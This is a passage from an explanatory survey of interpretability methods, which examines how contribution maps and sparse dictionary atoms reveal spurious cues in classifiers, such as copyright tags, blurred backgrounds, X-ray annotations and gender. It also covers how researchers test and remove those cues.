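The first explanation has strong evidence both for and against the class, while the second has one weak piece of evidence for it and none against. Removing all the active atoms lowers the score by 2 in each case. The two pairs of atoms span the same plane, so the plane's contribution is the same, but it is split differently between the atoms in each pair.

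Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find this kind of pattern across many seeds, models and types of autoencoder. For each atom, they estimate the probability that a similar one appears in another training run. The stable atoms carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. In artificial data with known atoms, autoencoders could recover such a subspace while learning different atoms within it from run to run.

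This makes the low matching rates less alarming, since an explanation could keep its main atoms even if most of the dictionary changed. But the finding concerns average effects over many inputs. An atom that is active on one token in 100,000 hardly affects the average, even if it decides the prediction on that token. Testing whether a particular explanation is stable would require explaining the same prediction with several dictionaries and comparing the contributions.

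Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the absolute coefficients were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. One can also list only atoms that recur across seeds and add the contributions of the others to the reconstruction error, or report one contribution for a whole recurring subspace. Reporting by subspace would give +2 for both dictionaries in the example, but the explanation would be less specific.

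However, a dictionary can easily be stable without containing anything learned from the network. If two training runs start with the same random atoms and keep them fixed, they end with identical dictionaries.

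## How people inspect particular classifications

Apart from testing explanation methods, researchers use them to check classifiers, mostly to find out whether correct labels depend on spurious cues.

### Chairs and dalmatians

Landecker and colleagues trained HMAX to tell chairs from dalmatians, using 60 photographs of each from Caltech-101. They split the photographs at random ten times, each time training on 30 per category and testing on the rest. The network's 1,000 stored patterns came from random regions of the training images. On average, the network labelled 94 percent of the test images correctly.

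In some correctly labelled photographs, the largest contributions came from the chair or the dog, while in others much of the contribution came from the background. This is easier to understand in one dalmatian photograph, where the background looked much like the dog. In one chair photograph, the researchers could not tell why the background counted in favour of "chair". They suggest that it may have counted against "dalmatian" instead. Because a single score separates the two classes, a background that looked unlike the dalmatian photographs could push the score towards "chair".

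The researchers inspected explanations for 60 test classifications and judged that 5 of the classifications relied more on the background than on the object. They call this inspection subjective and had no numerical measure to replace it. Even if every judgement was right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 18 percent, given a sample of 60.

The explanations are also coarse, because the radial basis rule spreads contributions almost evenly over each S2 node's window. If a window lies across the edge of a chair, the pixels on both sides receive similar contributions, even if only the chair's edge matched the stored pattern. Contributions far from the object can't arise this way, so they are better evidence that the background mattered.

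Landecker and colleagues edited one image to show both a dalmatian and a chair. The network labelled it "dalmatian", and the explanation had positive contributions near the chair and larger negative ones on the dog, which fits the label. The edited image doesn't test whether the background decided the five suspicious cases, and the researchers did not erase the backgrounds to see whether the labels changed.

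### Blurred backgrounds in animal photographs

Landecker found a more specific cue in AnimalDB, a set of 1,200 photographs, half of which contain an animal. His HMAX network detected whether an animal was present with about 78 percent accuracy, but in some correctly labelled animal photographs, the largest contributions came from the background. Looking through the data, he saw that many animal photographs had blurred backgrounds, while those without animals tended to be sharp everywhere. He attributes this difference to the professional photographers who took the pictures.

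Serre and colleagues had reported that HMAX did about as well on these photographs as people who saw them very briefly, and took this as evidence that HMAX works like the visual cortex. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence for that claim if HMAX relied on blur. Landecker adds that the claim could still be true. People might also have used the blur, and no one could tell from the accuracy figures whether they did.

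A contribution map shows which pixels affected the score, but not which of their properties did. The backgrounds could have influenced the score because they were blurred, or because they contained grass or leaves. One could test the effect of blur by blurring the backgrounds of photographs without animals and checking whether the network starts to label them "animal". Landecker reports no such test, so the blur explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

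### A copyright tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues tested a suspected cue by changing it. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Researchers now call a model a Clever Hans predictor if it gives right answers by using a spurious cue.

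The preprint *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One is a deep convolutional network. The other is a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the SIFT descriptors in eight regions of the image and passes the result to a linear support vector machine. The preprint reports their average precision, which is 100 if a classifier ranks every image of a class above all other images.

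| | Horses | Average over 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector classifier | 80.45 | 59.99 |
| Deep network | 81.60 | 72.12 |

The deep network performed much better than the Fisher vector classifier overall, but the two were almost equal on horses. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave very different explanations for their predictions. The network's contributions came mostly from the horse and rider. For one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's contributions came mainly from a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About 20 percent of the horse photographs had similar tags, which researchers had overlooked for almost a decade.

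Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", and the contributions in that corner disappeared while the rest of the map stayed the same. The deep network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

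The two changes support each other. Removing something can lower a score merely because the altered image looks unusual, but an unusual patch would be unlikely to produce the label "horse" on a picture of a car. However, the car was in a meadow, which is a likely place for a horse, so the picture may already have been close to that label. The test doesn't show that a tag would have the same effect on a car in a city street.

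The tag can't account for most of the classifier's success, since four fifths of the horse photographs had none. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, where the hurdles contributed to the score. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while in the deep network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat".

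The explanations of the deep network deserve more caution than those experiments. The researchers used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer, a setting that converged when Sixt and colleagues measured it. The map might therefore have highlighted the horse and rider even for another class. Removing the tag left the network's output almost unchanged, which is better evidence than the map.

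### Grouping the explanations

A person can examine only a small part of a large data set this way. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts explanations into groups:

1. Compute a contribution map for every image of a class.
2. Compare the maps and connect those that are similar, which gives a graph.
3. Use the graph to estimate how many groups there are and to sort the maps into them.
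4. Look at examples from each group and decide what the classifier was using.

The third step uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. Each diagonal entry is the number of connections one map has, and each connected pair has an entry of −1. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups. For example, if map 1 is connected only to map 2, and map 3 only to map 4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so one looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a large gap.

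For the Fisher vector classifier, comparing contribution maps gave four groups of horse photographs. In one group, the contributions were on a horse and rider, and in another they were on hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two, they were on the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because its relative position depends on the photograph's shape. A cue that appears in a different place in every image would be harder to find this way.

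SpRAy also found a cue that people had missed when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes manually. The deep network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. Aeroplane photographs mostly show sky, so their padding was a uniform blue, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. When the researchers padded the images differently, the network's output changed considerably. The same network had seemed sound on horses, so checking one class is poor evidence about another.

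Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to data sets with many more classes, such as ImageNet. They score each class higher when its groups of explanations are compact and far apart, so that people can inspect the highest-scoring classes first. But distinct groups can also reflect good strategies. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow.

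A search for images with unusual activations, which needs no explanations, can miss spurious cues. Anders and colleagues tested such a search on CIFAR-10 after adding a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images. It was barely better than chance at finding the marked images. It worked perfectly when they added the patch to images from all classes and changed the labels to "airplane", because the activations for a frog, for example, stand out among those for aeroplanes. Adding a small patch to an aeroplane changes the activations much less.

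### Measuring where contributions fall

Landecker and colleagues lacked a measure of how much an explanation depended on the object. The preprint by Lapuschkin and colleagues uses one for networks that play computer games, which compute a score for every possible action:

relative contribution = (contribution on the object / total contribution) × (area of the image / area of the object)

If an object covers 10 percent of the picture and receives 30 percent of the contribution, the ratio of contribution to size is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the object's contribution is proportional to its size.

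They applied this to *Breakout*, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained six networks, saved each one 200 times during training, and explained its decisions on the same 500 game states. Early in training, the relative contribution of the ball rose, followed by that of the paddle. After about 50 rounds of training, contribution began to increase at the sides of the wall, where a player can dig a tunnel and let the ball bounce behind the bricks. Gradient maps from the same networks did not respond to the tunnel.

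This is a more repeatable way to compare explanations than judging them by eye, but any fault in the maps affects the result. For these games, the researchers used the positive-only rule, which can be nearly insensitive to the output it is supposed to explain. The tunnel's growing contribution may therefore show only that the network's features had begun to respond to the tunnel, not why the network chose a particular action. The formula can also fail with rules that allow negative contributions, because the total may be close to zero.

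### Removing the cue from a network

Once someone has found a cue, the simplest repair is to delete the affected images and train again, but this also discards useful pictures of the object. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives. One adds the cue to images of other classes and continues the training, so that the cue no longer predicts a single label. The other leaves the learned weights alone and removes the cue's direction from the activations of one layer:

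new activation = a − [v · (a − r)]v

Here a is the activation, v is a unit vector that represents the cue, and r is the average activation of images without it. The formula sets every image's value along v to the average for images without the cue.

Suppose the first number in an activation measures the shape of a horse and the second measures the copyright tag. If v is (0, 1) and r is (2.5, 0), the formula changes a tagged horse's activation from (5, 2) to (5, 0), removing the tag's value and leaving the horse's unchanged.

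But the direction has to be estimated from examples, and it may be partly wrong. If the tagged photographs also showed clearer horses, the estimated direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Then r has a value of 1.5 along v, and the formula changes images that never had a tag.

| Untagged image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | (5, 0) | (4.1, −1.2) |
| No horse | (0, 0) | (0.9, 1.2) |

The difference in the horse number shrinks from 5 to 3.2, so the repair has damaged the evidence that the classifier should use. Anders and colleagues state that their method assumes all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v.

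Other researchers have tried to repair networks by penalising contributions from the wrong parts of an image during training. Anders and colleagues warn that this may not change what the network uses, because earlier work showed that a network can be altered to produce almost any contribution map while its predictions stay the same. If the map no longer shows the unwanted contributions after training, one still has to change the cue in the input and check the output again to see whether the repair worked.

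### Text on chest X-rays

The cue can also come from a network that someone else trained. Foundation models are large networks that turn images or texts into lists of numbers, which other people use to build classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied such models, including PubMedCLIP, which had learned to match medical images with their captions.

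They used PubMedCLIP to build a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined two sources. A large pre-pandemic collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied only negative images. A smaller collection on GitHub supplied all the positive images and some negative ones. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

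The model's overall accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6 percent. It labelled all the NIH images correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2 percent, and it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative GitHub images. That was about ten of only 25 images, but the error is still large enough to matter.

To look for the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues explained why PubMedCLIP represented two X-rays as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying corresponding numbers in the two representations and adding the products. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides this sum among pairs of parts, one from each X-ray.

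For example, suppose one number in the representation is 4 for the first X-ray and 3 for the second, so their product adds 12 to the similarity between the X-rays. LRP traces 3 of the 4 to written text and 1 to the lungs. For the second X-ray, it traces 2 of the 3 to text and 1 to the lungs.

| | Text in the second image (2) | Lungs in the second image (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Text in the first image (3)** | 6 | 3 |
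| **Lungs in the first image (1)** | 2 | 1 |

The four products sum to 12, and half of the similarity comes from text in both images. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise found that the similarity in pairs of COVID-positive X-rays came from text-like annotations. They conclude that relying on text made it hard for the classifier to separate positive and negative images within the GitHub collection.

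The explanation makes this account plausible, but the poor accuracy alone doesn't establish it, because the two collections may also have differed in brightness, equipment or the patients' ages. The researchers tested repairs on other tasks but not on the X-rays. The breakdown by source also revealed the errors without any explanation method, although, unlike BiLRP, it required knowing which collection each image came from.

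### Logos on trucks

Kauffmann and colleagues ran the corresponding test on CLIP, a general model trained to match images from the internet with text. They built a classifier for eight kinds of truck. Using BiLRP, they found that CLIP's representations of two garbage trucks were similar partly because both photographs had a logo in the lower left corner. They then added a logo to every test image, so that the logo no longer helped to identify the class. To repair CLIP, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text.

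| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with a logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text feature maps | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise altered versions of the same image without captions. The logo hardly affected them or the network trained with labels, so it did not simply make the photographs harder to recognise. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, and removing the text feature maps restored almost all of the loss. This is much better evidence than the explanation alone, because removing the maps improved accuracy on images with a misleading cue.

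A repair like this can make the model worse at other tasks. Someone might use CLIP to read road signs, for example, where text is the right evidence. The 85.2 percent on ordinary trucks shows that the repair did no harm on that task, but it doesn't measure the effect on others.

The evidence was less clear for photographs of fish, in which all the models they examined focused on people. When the researchers balanced the classes and kept only photographs that contained people, Barlow Twins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 percent and SimCLR from 82.2 to 78.6. The network trained with labels also fell, from 86.2 to 84.2, so the selected photographs may have been somewhat harder. Subtracting this 2-point drop leaves a decline of about 5.5 points for Barlow Twins and 1.6 for SimCLR.

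### A cue that pixels cannot name

As with AnimalDB, a factory inspection case involved image sharpness. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple program that detects faulty products by measuring how far a product's photograph is from photographs of good products. LRP assigned most of the contribution to the actual defects but some to irrelevant background.

To find out what mattered in the background, they added a step that converts the image into a sum of wave patterns and then converts it back. The two conversions cancel, so the prediction stays the same, but LRP can stop in between and assign contributions to coarse or fine patterns instead of pixels. Most of the background's contribution came from very fine patterns.

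A better method of shrinking photographs smooths out such patterns, so they predicted that using it would make the program miss more defects. When they switched to that method, the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent, and the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. After they added a blurring step at the input, F1 was 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one.

A similar analysis might have helped Landecker, whose maps could show where the background was but not that blur was the property that mattered. Whoever chooses the parts to explain also limits which cues the explanation can reveal.

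### Deleting atoms from a profession classifier

People can also use sparse codes to name a cue, because an atom can respond to a property that occurs in many words or pixels. Marks and colleagues used their circuits to repair a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether a person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn either profession or gender.

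"Sparse Feature Circuits" introduces a method called SHIFT and tests it on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. The researchers found the atoms that affected the classifier's output and examined the texts on which each atom was active. One atom responded to words related to women in biographies of women. The researchers judged that it probably made the classifier rely on gender, so they set it to zero. Another responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), which they considered relevant to the task. SHIFT thus uses a person's judgement instead of a training set in which gender and profession are independent.

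Testing the result requires biographies of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table compares the figures *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports for SHIFT with those for two imaginary classifiers. "Gender" is how often the output matches the person's gender when we read "professor" as male and "nurse" as female.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender |
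|---|---|---|
| Uses only gender | 50% | 100% |
| After SHIFT deleted atoms | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Perfect at profession | 100% | 50% |

After the deletions, the classifier's results were much closer to those in the last row than to those in the first. *Decoding Dark Matter* also reports that deleting atoms produced a larger improvement than any other step of SHIFT.

The classifier still depended somewhat on gender. It was right 88.5 percent of the time overall, and its output matched gender 54 percent of the time. The output matches gender when the classifier is right about a male professor or female nurse, or wrong about a female professor or male nurse. Because the four groups are equally large, its accuracy must have been about 92.5 percent on the first pair of groups and 84.5 percent on the second. It was therefore still 8 percentage points worse on people whose gender did not fit the pattern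 in the training data.

Part of the remaining problem may come from the reconstruction errors, which nobody can inspect and delete selectively. *Decoding Dark Matter* trained sparse autoencoders specialised for this kind of text and found more atoms in what had been error nodes. Using them in SHIFT improved profession accuracy by a further 1.7 percent.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models, using a method called CircuitLasso to find the relevant atoms. Its profession accuracy was similar to SHIFT's, and its gender accuracy was close to 50 percent. It also needed fewer atoms and much less computing time, especially on large models. The result therefore does not depend on one model or one way of finding the circuit, but all these tests use the same data set and a cue that the researchers knew about beforehand.

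### From an explanation to a test

In the more convincing cases, researchers first explain some predictions and form a hypothesis about a cue. They then change the cue in the input, or the atoms that represent it, and test the classifier on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

| Case | Suspected cue | Change | Test of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs and dalmatians | Background | None | None |
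| AnimalDB | Blur | None | None |
| Horses | Copyright tag | Removed it and pasted it elsewhere | Example images |
| Trucks | Logo | Added it to all images; removed feature maps | Accuracy on the altered test set |
| Professions | Gender | Deleted atoms | Accuracy on balanced biographies |

The last step needs different data because an ordinary test set usually contains the same cue as the training set. If Lapuschkin and colleagues had made their classifier ignore the copyright tag, its accuracy on PASCAL VOC might have fallen, since the tag predicts horses there. Someone who looked only at that accuracy would conclude that the repair had made the classifier worse.

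The sequence also works for a single output of a language model. Lindsey and colleagues followed it when they replaced the Texas atoms with California ones for the Dallas prompt, although this replacement did not test whether the model uses the same steps for other questions.

### How much depends on the inspector

These cases show that explanations can help researchers find faults, but not how often they do. Researchers tend to publish a striking fault and rarely report how many classes, images or atoms they examined without finding one. Landecker and colleagues did give a total, reporting 5 of 60. The copyright tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs, but we don't know how many comparable cues the researchers missed in other classes.

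Experts in the method examined maps for every class and still overlooked the padding on aeroplane photographs, so an inspection that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a classifier is sound. Anders and colleagues likewise say that an inspection's success depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the subject. The examiner also needs that knowledge to decide whether a cue is spurious, as with the hurdles in horse photographs.

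The cases don't show which explanation method is best either. A copyright tag occupies a small, fixed area, so covering patches of the image one at a time might have revealed it too. Lapuschkin and colleagues' evidence that the classifier used the tag came from cutting it out and pasting it in, and that evidence would be just as good if they had found the tag by chance.

To measure what the explanations add, researchers would have to compare people who see them with people who see only the images and predictions. In the cases above, the researchers inspected their own explanations without such a comparison. A fair test would also need some classifiers that use no spurious cue. Suppose 8 out of 10 people with contribution maps report a problem in a classifier that relies on a copyright tag, but 7 out of 10 also report one in a classifier that doesn't. The first result alone would make the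 maps look useful, although they hardly help people tell the two classifiers apart.
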